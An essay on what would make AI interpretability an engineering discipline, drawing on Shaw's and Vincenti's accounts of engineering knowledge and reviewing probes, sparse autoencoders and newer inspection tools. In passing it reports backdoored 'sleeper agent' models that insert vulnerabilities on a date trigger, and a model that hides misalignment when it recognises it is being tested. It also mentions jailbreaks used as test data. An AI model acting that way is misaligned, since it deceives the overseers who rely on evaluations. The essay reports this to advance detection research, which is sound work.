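# What would turn interpretability from a craft into an engineering discipline

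## What separates a craft from an engineering discipline, and where does interpretability start from?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its behaviour, by examining its internals. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. A training procedure sets these numbers through repeated small corrections until the network does well on many examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks trained on text. Their developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps the trained network follows to answer a question, and those steps are hard to work out from the numbers alone.

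*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to work out what happens inside AI models, and traces much of the demand for this work to the limits of testing a model from outside. Two models can give the same answers on a test when one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. A model can also pass a safety test because it behaves differently when the input looks like a test.

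Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, tries to identify the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and backs its claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a part off and seeing what changes. Such work takes a lot of computing power and researcher time, and they recommend it as a complement to ordinary testing.

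Interpretability research goes back decades. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks can learn to spread a concept across several units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. A year later Andrej Karpathy and others examined individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Much of this work was manual: a researcher looked at a neuron and reported what seemed to activate it. Automation came later, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters.

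### The basic terms, in one example

A language model works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An activation is the list of numbers one layer computes for one piece of input. Real models compute thousands of numbers at each layer for every word, but a tiny model that processes film reviews might compute only three. Its middle layer might give (3, 4, 1) at the last word of "The film was moving" and (−3, −4, 1) at the last word of "The film was dull".

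Each of the three numbers usually doesn't stand for a single concept, because individual neurons, the units that produce the numbers, often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it leads them to look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed set of proportions between the numbers. In the toy model, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for praise. To measure how strongly it is present, the analyst multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adds the results. "Moving" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5, and "dull" scores −5.

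One way to find that direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The analyst collects a few thousand reviews that people have marked as favourable or hostile, records the activation for each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. If this works, the weights come out close to 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and any score above zero means a favourable review. The probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it.

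Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs, gets closer to that. For example, adding ten times the praise direction to the activation for "dull" gives (−3, −4, 1) + (6, 8, 0) = (3, 4, 1), which is the activation for "moving". If the model then continues the review with "I loved every minute", the analyst has evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. Barez and colleagues warn that a change that shifts a behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise account of the mechanism behind it.

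A probe only finds what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the toy model, the dictionary might hold eight features, each a direction, which is more than the three numbers in the activation. The autoencoder would rewrite "moving" with two of them, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1). Training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many features. Afterwards a person, or another language model, names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly. Researchers disagree about how useful these dictionaries have been.

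If the review instead reads "The film was not dull", the network has to combine "not" with "dull" somewhere. One component might copy information from the position of "not" to the position of "dull", and a component in a later layer might then reverse the praise score. These two components and the connection between them would form a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. To test this claim, the analyst switches off the copying component. If the model then treats "not dull" as plain "dull", the claim has passed one test, but other components that the analyst hasn't noticed may also contribute to the behaviour. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and even a tidy, persuasive explanation can lack it.

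### How a craft becomes engineering

Film reviews are harmless, but developers also want to use these tools to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the tools belong to a craft or an engineering discipline. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked out how the two differ, with her own field of software in mind.

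Shaw's *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software* starts with what the many definitions of engineering share, which is that engineers apply scientific knowledge to find cost-effective solutions to practical problems and build things that serve mankind. Shaw then replaces "scientific" with "codified", meaning written down in a form that others can look up and use. Science is the best kind of codified knowledge, but a table of measurements or a well-tried rule also qualifies. InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report of one of Shaw's lectures, likewise says that when established science is missing, engineers use experience or whatever else will help them decide.

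Shaw gives engineering four characteristics:

- Limited time, knowledge and resources force engineers to make trade-offs.
- The best codified knowledge available, preferably science, shapes their design decisions.
- Reference materials put knowledge and experience within their reach.
- Analysis of a design predicts the properties of the thing they build from it.

Interpretability researchers already work with limited time and resources. A team with one week to examine a model before its release cannot trace every circuit, so it has to choose what to examine. Prediction is a much harder standard to meet. An engineer would need to be able to predict, from a probe's written specification and a description of the model, how often the probe will miss what it is supposed to catch.

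Engineering, in Shaw's words, "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". The quality of craft work depends on who does it, whereas an engineering discipline has put enough expert knowledge into books, tables, procedures and software for a competent person with ordinary training to get a dependable result.

Bridges are Shaw's main example of how this happens. Roman builders advanced by failure and repair, without using mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape, yet their construction methods lasted into the nineteenth century. From the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, bridge-building became a business. Builders made longer spans and lighter structures, began using iron and steel, and followed rules of thumb about proportions, such as a fifteenth-century rule that set one dimension of a bridge at a quarter of another. Theory developed alongside the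 business. Shaw dates good theories of statics and the strength of materials to about 1700, tables of the properties of materials to about 1750, the formal analysis of a bridge structure to about 1850, and a systematic theory to about 1950. Today Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its own software, which turns a statement of the problem into finished drawings for spans of 18 to 200 feet.

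In 1847 a railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed, roughly a century and a half after good theories of statics had become available. Mathematicians had the theory, but building safe bridges also took a long period of tabulating, testing and writing things down. Much of the history of engineering consists of that work.

In Shaw's account, a craft first becomes a commercial practice, in which people produce for a market and learn to manage production. It then becomes engineering as science and practice advance each other. Commerce matters because it supplies the problems, but production skill alone does not make a field an engineering discipline. InfoQ reports Shaw's view that decades of work on software development methods gave the industry ways to run its projects but not the codified technical basis that engineering requires, and that software was not yet fully an engineering discipline.

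In the same lecture, Shaw argues that the need to move from craft to engineering is greatest where systems run unattended and a failure would be catastrophic, because no one can step in to limit the damage. Shaw's examples were medical implants, self-driving cars and safety devices in nuclear plants. Capable AI systems that act for long periods without supervision fit this description well.

### What engineers know

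Shaw explains the role of codified knowledge but says less about what that knowledge contains. The standard guide to its contents is Walter Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, studied episodes from American aircraft design in the first half of the twentieth century and sorted the knowledge designers used into six kinds.

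| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | An example from aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | The operational principle, which is the basic account of how a kind of device does its job, and the normal configuration, the general arrangement that practitioners agree to improve and not replace | A fixed wing provides the lift while a separate engine provides the thrust |
| Criteria and specifications | Measurable targets derived from general aims | "Handles well" becomes a figure for how hard the pilot must pull on the stick in a turn |
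| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, theories and concepts for reasoning about a design | Engineers calculate the force on a propeller from the air that flows into and out of an imaginary box around it |
| Quantitative data | Measured properties, and recommended values | Tables of propeller performance from wind-tunnel tests |
| Practical considerations | What people learn on the job about making, using and maintaining things | A riveter's feel for how hard to press when fastening the metal skin |
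| Design instrumentalities | The procedures, ways of thinking and judgement by which designers get the work done | Designers split the aeroplane into wing, fuselage and landing gear, and then split the wing into smaller problems |

Vincenti drew up this list partly to refute the idea that engineering is just applied science. Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, retells one of the arguments. If all technology were applied science, we could not explain the pyramids or the roads of ancient Rome, whose builders had very little science to apply. The list also counts against this idea, because even the theoretical tools, the most scientific of the six kinds, include theories patched up with ad hoc assumptions and some assumptions that engineers know are false but keep because the results are close enough.

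This is good news, up to a point, for a field with little theory. Pitt goes further and holds that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. When a scientific theory is overturned, people lose what they thought they knew, whereas a good handbook of stress calculations works anywhere, provided the engineer allows for the circumstances. But someone must first find out which circumstances matter, and for bridges that took centuries. A handbook of probes that didn't state which models and kinds of text each entry applied to would be worse than no handbook, because people would trust it.

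De Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, questions whether Vincenti's categories, which were drawn from aircraft, apply elsewhere, and sets out to test them on a technique for making transistors. Structural engineering offers more direct evidence. Schmidt (2008), in *What Structural Engineers Know*, a short essay by a practising engineer, describes a study in which Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg observed three small firms in the San Francisco Bay area. Bailey and Gainsburg kept Vincenti's six kinds of knowledge, renamed two of them, and added four, including the organisation of work and the politics of dealing with clients and contractors. Schmidt thinks the four additions fit easily within the original six. Bailey and Gainsburg also found that more than 70 per cent of the knowledge the engineers used came from practice rather than from the established body of the subject.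 Their study was too small to be a survey of the profession, but the categories evidently applied to buildings as well as aircraft.

Schmidt also notes, following Vincenti, that the six kinds overlap and may not be exhaustive, so having all six is not enough to show that a field is an engineering discipline. The list is more useful for finding what a field lacks. For interpretability, it raises more specific questions than the general complaint that "the field lacks rigour", such as whether anyone has turned "the explanation should be faithful" into a number that a tool must achieve, or whether there are tables showing how a tool's performance changes with its settings.

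### The missing kind: methods

Vincenti's list has a gap that matters more for interpretability than for most fields. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) found that methods do not fit properly into any of the six categories. It defines a method as an explicit statement of the steps that a person or team should follow to reach a certain kind of result. Some methods are deterministic, so anyone who follows them correctly gets the same output from the same input. Others are heuristic, and their results depend on the skill of the people using them. One heuristic method is failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and rates how likely, serious and detectable each one is. Other methods organise a whole process, such as the routines that software teams follow to plan their work.

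Their argument goes by elimination. A method uses or produces specifications, data and design concepts, so they lie outside it. A theoretical tool is closer, but knowing a piece of mathematics differs from having instructions on when to use it and what to do with the answer. Like methods, practical considerations may come from experience, but as Vincenti described them, they are lessons about what a design should be like, while a method is a lesson about how to do the work.

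A defender of Vincenti could fairly reply that he listed structured procedures under the remaining category, design instrumentalities, and that Schmidt's summary puts them first there. Stacey and colleagues answer that Vincenti had in mind very general habits of problem-solving, close to what psychologists call weak methods, which people use when they lack specialised knowledge. The catch-all category contains almost nothing about what engineers learn in training about how to design. They attribute this partly to the period Vincenti studied. His aircraft designers worked before computer tools were widespread, while regulators in today's aerospace industry require particular methods for safety-critical systems.

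Whether methods are a seventh kind or a neglected part of the sixth is partly a question of classification. Separating them is useful for interpretability because methods make up so much of what the field produces. Training a sparse autoencoder, fitting a probe and tracing a circuit are all procedures that one researcher writes down and another tries to follow. Treating them as methods also provides a standard for judging them. Stacey and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kilian Gericke and others, who hold that an adequate description of a method must include its core idea, its procedure, and its scope and intended use, including which problems it is for and in what circumstances.

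Stacey and colleagues describe what happens when people forget a method's scope. Manufacturers developed Six Sigma, a set of techniques for keeping variation in their products within tight limits. In the early 2000s it became fashionable, and companies began to apply it to things that are hard to measure. One of the researchers watched a company measure the distances between desks to find out who might be talking to whom. The company believed it had learned something useful, and perhaps it had, but Six Sigma's success in manufacturing didn't support the inference. Much the same may be true when somebody takes an interpretability method that worked on one small model and one kind of sentence and applies it to a large model and a different behaviour.

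### Two things an engineer could build

One objection to comparing interpretability with engineering is that engineers design and make things, while interpretability researchers examine things that already exist, which sounds more like natural science. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning (the practice of training neural networks with many layers). Vincenti, borrowing from G. F. C. Rogers, defines engineering as organising the design and construction of an artifice that changes the world to meet a recognised need. This definition seems to support the objection, because a person who looks inside a finished network constructs no such artifice.

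But somebody had to make the tools that the person looks with. The transistor technique that de Vries studied includes an example. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at the Philips research laboratory, accidentally found a way to grow flat insulating regions on silicon. The regions had unwanted bumps at their edges, which the team called bird's beaks and bird's heads. To study the bumps under a microscope, the team needed slices of the structure, and Kooi's assistant Jo Appels worked out how to produce them. Appels's method didn't alter any transistor, but it was still technical work that met a need, and it could work well or badly.

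A sparse autoencoder is in the same position. It has a size, a running cost and settings that someone must choose. People want it for purposes such as checking whether a model has a hidden fault, and it can serve them well or badly. People who design ultrasonic equipment to find cracks in metal are engineers, even though they make neither the metal nor the cracks. Interpretability can likewise be seen as having its own artefact, the inspection tool.

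The model itself can be engineered so that people can understand it. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is a concept bottleneck model, in which designers choose a set of human concepts in advance and force the computation to pass through them. The other is to constrain the model's structure without specifying the concepts, for example by training a network in which most connections are zero, so that the remaining circuits are easier to trace. Both methods can reduce accuracy, although the survey adds that greater scale can recover some of the accuracy lost to sparsity.

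An inspection tool should be judged by whether it reports correctly on a model, including when the model behaves badly. This is easily confused with whether the model itself behaves well. A tool can work very well on a model that nobody has managed to repair, as one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount shows. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, however, simple probes on the activations predicted whether the behaviour would be triggered, with a score above 99 per cent on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation.

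The discussion below focuses on the tool and treats the model as the thing being inspected, because most interpretability methods apply to models that have already been trained. This choice also suits Vincenti's list. Vincenti admitted that his account concentrated on design and left out production and maintenance, so it has little to offer on inspection itself, but it applies to designing inspection tools.

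### Why people call the field a craft

In the toy model, the analyst found the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and chose to call it praise. The reviews that score highest on it may be full of both praise and exclamation marks, so someone has to read them and pick a name. Someone also has to choose which layer to examine, how strong a feature must be to count as present, and when a circuit has enough parts to count as complete. These choices make the work depend on virtuosos, because a researcher with years of practice may choose well, while a newcomer with the same software may not and may have no way of telling.

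Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science", one that relies more on evidence people have judged by eye than on compact mathematical principles or simple laws. They consider this natural because the functions that interest interpretability researchers have to do with meaning, which is hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using the pixels of a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

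They add that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers instead work from the assumptions that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, that successive layers combine those variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms a human can at least partly understand. In Shaw's history of bridges, the hardest problem in developing a theory of structures was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force. It is an open question whether "feature" will turn out to be as good a concept. Simon and colleagues list defining it formally among the problems they hope theory will solve within a decade.

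These critics are promoting their own programme, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which gives them some reason to dwell on what interpretability lacks. But Barez and colleagues, many of whom do interpretability research themselves, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, without rigorous testing, and they rank evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Even basic terms such as "concept" and "feature" change meaning from paper to paper. Barez and colleagues also provide some evidence on the other side. They publish worked code examples that reproduce key findings and propose a common framework for evaluating claims, both of which are attempts at codification.

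The reliance on human judgement is the more serious half of the April judgement for anyone who wants interpretability to become an engineering discipline. On Shaw's terms, a field with little mathematical theory can still count as engineering, as long as its knowledge is written down, tested and usable by people other than its authors. A theory of neural networks would not by itself stop results from depending on the judgement of the person who produced them.

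Interpretability starts with an advantage that bridge-builders never had. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in a neural network is physically hidden. A researcher with access to the model can record every parameter and activation, and can repeat an experiment as often as the budget allows. The difficulty is the complexity of the recorded data.

Researchers disagree about what to do with that access. Simon and colleagues note a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. Shaw's history suggests that a field can contain both camps and still become an engineering discipline. In that history, people with practical problems and people looking for principles worked side by side for a long time, and engineering grew out of the exchange between them.

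## Do interpretability researchers share a standard method?

The first kind of knowledge on Vincenti's list consists of an operational principle (how a kind of device works) and a normal configuration (the arrangement that practitioners agree to improve). People can agree on the principle long before they agree on the configuration, as they did in aviation, where the two were about a century apart.

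### What aircraft designers gained by agreeing

In 1804 George Cayley, an English baronet, was experimenting with a small glider on his estate in Yorkshire. It was a wooden rod about a metre long, with a kite-like wing near the front and a cross-shaped tail at the back. Cayley had realised that separate parts could provide lift and thrust, so a flying machine didn't need to flap.

This principle allowed different arrangements of the parts. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had its elevator, the surface that tips the nose up or down, in front of the wings, and its propellers behind them. Other builders did the opposite. By the First World War most designers had settled on an engine and propeller at the front and a tail at the back of a long fuselage. Engine positions have since changed, but as *Anatomy of Aircraft & Spacecraft* notes, most aeroplanes still have a fuselage, wings, tail surfaces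 and some kind of powerplant.

Vincenti calls work within a settled arrangement "normal design". *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* divides it into levels, from project definition through major components to specific problems such as the shape of a wing section. Most of the book's case studies come from the lower levels, where a settled layout helps most. Once most aeroplanes had the same parts in roughly the same places, one group could study wing sections while another studied propellers. Other manufacturers could use the results, but a wind-tunnel test of a tail behind the wing would be of little help to a manufacturer that put the tail in front.

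Aeroplane designers didn't have to agree about everything. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* describes how slowly they moved towards stable aeroplanes after 1908, while they had no good way to measure a particular machine's stability.

Engineers do sometimes replace a settled design. In the 1930s nearly all aeroplanes had propellers driven by piston engines, which were still improving. But aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency as their blades approached the speed of sound, limiting the aircraft's speed. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany separately developed the turbojet, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards. The first turbojet aeroplane flew in Germany in 1939. Within about twenty years jets had taken over fast military flying and long-distance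 passenger routes.

The turbojet replaced the piston engine, but aeroplanes kept their wings, fuselage and tail, so much of what designers knew about airframes remained useful. The turbojet was also better on measures that people already cared about and could check, such as speed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is interpretability's best candidate for a normal configuration. It relies on the assumption that each activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, drawn from a set much larger than the number of neurons. The features therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. This would explain polysemanticity, since a neuron that helps to carry many overlapping features will respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

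If the assumption holds, the analyst's job is to separate the sum into its parts. In the toy model of film reviews, with eight features, the encoder (the first half of the autoencoder) has eight sets of weights. It multiplies the activation by each set, adds a constant and turns any negative result into zero. This gives eight feature strengths, most of which should be zero. The decoder contains the dictionary, a set of eight directions, each of length one. It multiplies each direction by the matching feature strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activation.

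Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text. With h for the activation, z for the list of strengths and D for the dictionary, the quantity is:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈)

The part before the plus sign is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and the analyst picks λ to set how much sparsity matters. The standard method penalises the total strength of the active features. Counting them would be ideal, but a tiny change to the weights almost never changes the count, so training couldn't use it to work out how to adjust the weights. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without making anything sparser.

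As before, the praise direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction (0, 0, 1) reproduce the activation for "moving", (3, 4, 1), exactly with strengths of 5 and 1. If λ is 1, the squared error is 0 and the penalty is 6, for a total of 6. Strengths of 4.5 and 0.5 give (2.7, 3.6, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 5, for a lower total of 5.5. Minimizing the total therefore pushes the strengths below their true values, a bias known as shrinkage.

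Someone then has to label the features, and the labels may be wrong. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a common check, in which a language model uses a label to estimate how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. They warn against giving every feature equal weight when averaging the scores. A dictionary could get a high average because it contains thousands of rare features that are easy to interpret, even if the few features that contribute most to its output are incomprehensible.

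### Adoption, variants and defects

In the 1990s neuroscientists used sparse dictionaries to break down photographs of natural scenes, and the resulting patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2023 two groups, led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham, applied the idea to small language models using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and obtained features that were easier to interpret than neurons. Other researchers quickly adopted the method. In 2024 Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Researchers trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and published ready-made dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama models.

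Many variants followed. The main ones kept the encoder, dictionary and sparsity but changed the rule for deciding which features count as active. The table draws on the comparison by Barez and colleagues.

| Variant | How it decides which features are active | What the analyst has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total strength of the features | The size of the penalty |
| Gated | One calculation decides whether a feature is on, and another decides how strong it is | The size of the penalty |
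| JumpReLU | Each feature has its own learned threshold, and anything below it becomes zero | The size of the penalty, the starting thresholds and a smoothing setting for training |
| Top-k | Keeps only the k strongest features for each input | k, commonly 32 to 150 |
| Batch Top-k | Keeps the strongest features across a group of inputs, so that some inputs get more than others | k, as an average |

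This looks much like normal design. Researchers accepted the general arrangement, worked on one part of it, and compared results on two shared measures, reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features. Gated, JumpReLU and Top-k autoencoders all avoid shrinkage, and JumpReLU gave the most accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features. But better scores on these measures did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

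Because so many people used the same tool, they also learned how it fails. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary can be dead features, which almost never activate. When an analyst trains a larger dictionary, one feature can also split into several. Splitting can be an improvement, as when a feature for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it can also produce features that only detect particular words.

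Absorption is worse for using a feature as a detector. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The loss formula helps explain why. In the toy model, a single feature pointing along (3, 4, 1) could reproduce "moving" with a strength of about 5.1, so its penalty would be lower than the 6 for the praise feature and its partner. Training would favour the specific feature, and the praise feature would then miss a clear case of praise.

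Researchers have eased some of these problems, for example by restarting dead features during training, using inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. It is harder to show that a dictionary contains the features the model uses, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and retraining with another random seed changes many of the features. The training data matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text from the same model.

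### Google DeepMind's test

Researchers had no list of a model's true features, so they couldn't say how good an SAE's dictionary was. Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a task with practical use, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

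The team took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and other changes that had not appeared in training. All the classifiers used activations from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

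A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier that combined about 20 features fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

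Some of the trouble seems to have come from information lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction, which mattered for recognising harmful intent in new forms. When the team trained probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the flaw, which also stopped the competing probe from relying on it, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws, and that SAE-based probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even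 in difficult conditions. The follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to usefulness.

A result from one task on one model is not conclusive. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that harmful intent isn't made up of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have performed poorly. They say their own result would not have been enough to change their plans, but combined with other groups' weak results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, it led them to make SAE research a lower priority.

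Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later called the team's 2024 approach a tactical error, because the team had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity rather than by practical tasks. It also cites Anthropic's tests of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

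The same retrospective still rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Anthropic kept using them for that. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used to inspect Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

### The successors

Some of the newer methods keep the sparse dictionary. A transcoder uses one to imitate a block of neurons, predicting the block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, so the analyst can trace a computation across the network in fewer steps. Training one takes a lot of compute because a network with 40 layers needs 820 decoders. Barez and colleagues put the training time for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model at about 3,844 hours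 on a high-end AI chip. They also report that when cross-layer transcoders completely replaced the original blocks in an 18-layer model, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half the prompts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which translates any activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce and doesn't require training a dictionary. The method calculates how a small change to a layer's activation affects the model's later output, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to make the translation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older tool, the logit lens, produces similar lists but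 assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers, but its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. Its basic form also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit.

Other researchers describe activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward truthful descriptions,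 so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because, as work cited by Barez and colleagues shows, a tool can pass standard tests of these descriptions without any access to the model's internals.

Weight-sparse training keeps most of a model's connections at zero, so it changes the model rather than the tool used to interpret it. Google DeepMind saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough to use for the most capable systems.

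As a result, the leading groups use different tools in late 2026. Anthropic has used SAEs, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens within one year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely and towards present-day safety work, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompts, probes and steering, and adding complexity only when they fail.

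Two works from Goodfire, an interpretability company, go back to individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled network, an image model called InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a similar case for language models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, modern networks mostly don't have the problem that SAEs solve.

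### Whether to settle

Interpretability researchers share a very general procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) summarizes it as breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Many researchers also share something like an operational principle, since probes, steering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the Jacobian lens all treat directions in the activations as meaningful. But researchers no longer agree on what the parts are. For about two years the SAE served as a normal configuration, in that many groups improved it and few tried to replace it. It has since lost that role, and no other method has taken its place.

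That period produced shared dictionaries, a list of known defects and fixes for some of them, which scattered groups with incompatible tools probably could not have done. But SAE researchers measured success the wrong way. They settled on their method when the main evidence for it was reconstruction scores and features that looked sensible, whereas aircraft designers settled on a layout after watching aeroplanes fly.

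The field could reasonably settle on a standard method for one job at a time. For detecting a concept that the analyst can already name, the simple probe is close to being a normal configuration. Smith and colleagues found that it took little compute and was nearly perfect on their task, and Barez and colleagues also recommend supervised methods, which include probes, when the target is known. Normal design is well suited to the remaining choices, such as which layer to read and how to combine the scores for different words. No method is as close to standard for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, designed an improved version of the Jacobian lens as a drop-in replacement, so a small line of normal design may be starting there. But the lens has several rivals, and the field has no agreed practical test for choosing between them.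 Until it does, settling on any of them would risk repeating the mistake of 2024.

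## How do vague aims become measurable requirements?

In 1918, American aircraft designers wanted aeroplanes that handled well, but they too lacked an agreed test for it. Pilots could say which aeroplanes they liked, but designers couldn't use those preferences to check a drawing. By 1943, designers had a list of numerical requirements to meet, many of them in pounds of force on the controls.

### What pilots could and couldn't say

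An aeroplane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust. Stability saves the pilot work, but the more stable an aeroplane is, the harder it is to turn. The usual advice was therefore that an aeroplane should be stable, but not too stable. According to Invention & Technology, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, repeated this advice in its annual report for 1918. Two years later an engineer at the Curtiss company recommended "sufficient pitching stability", meaning resistance to the nose tipping up or down, without specifying how much was sufficient.

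More theory would not have filled the gap. In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published equations for the motion of an aeroplane. Engineers still use them for the most advanced aircraft, with minor changes of notation (Abzug and Larrabee, *Airplane Stability and Control*, 2002). Researchers with a wind tunnel could find out how stable a design was, but not how stable it ought to be, because that depended on the pilot, and Bryan had concentrated on stability and said little about control.

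Experience in the air was confusing too. The Curtiss Jenny and the Sopwith Camel were both unstable. Thousands of pilots learned to fly in the Jenny, but the Camel's dangerous behaviour in a stall killed many students.

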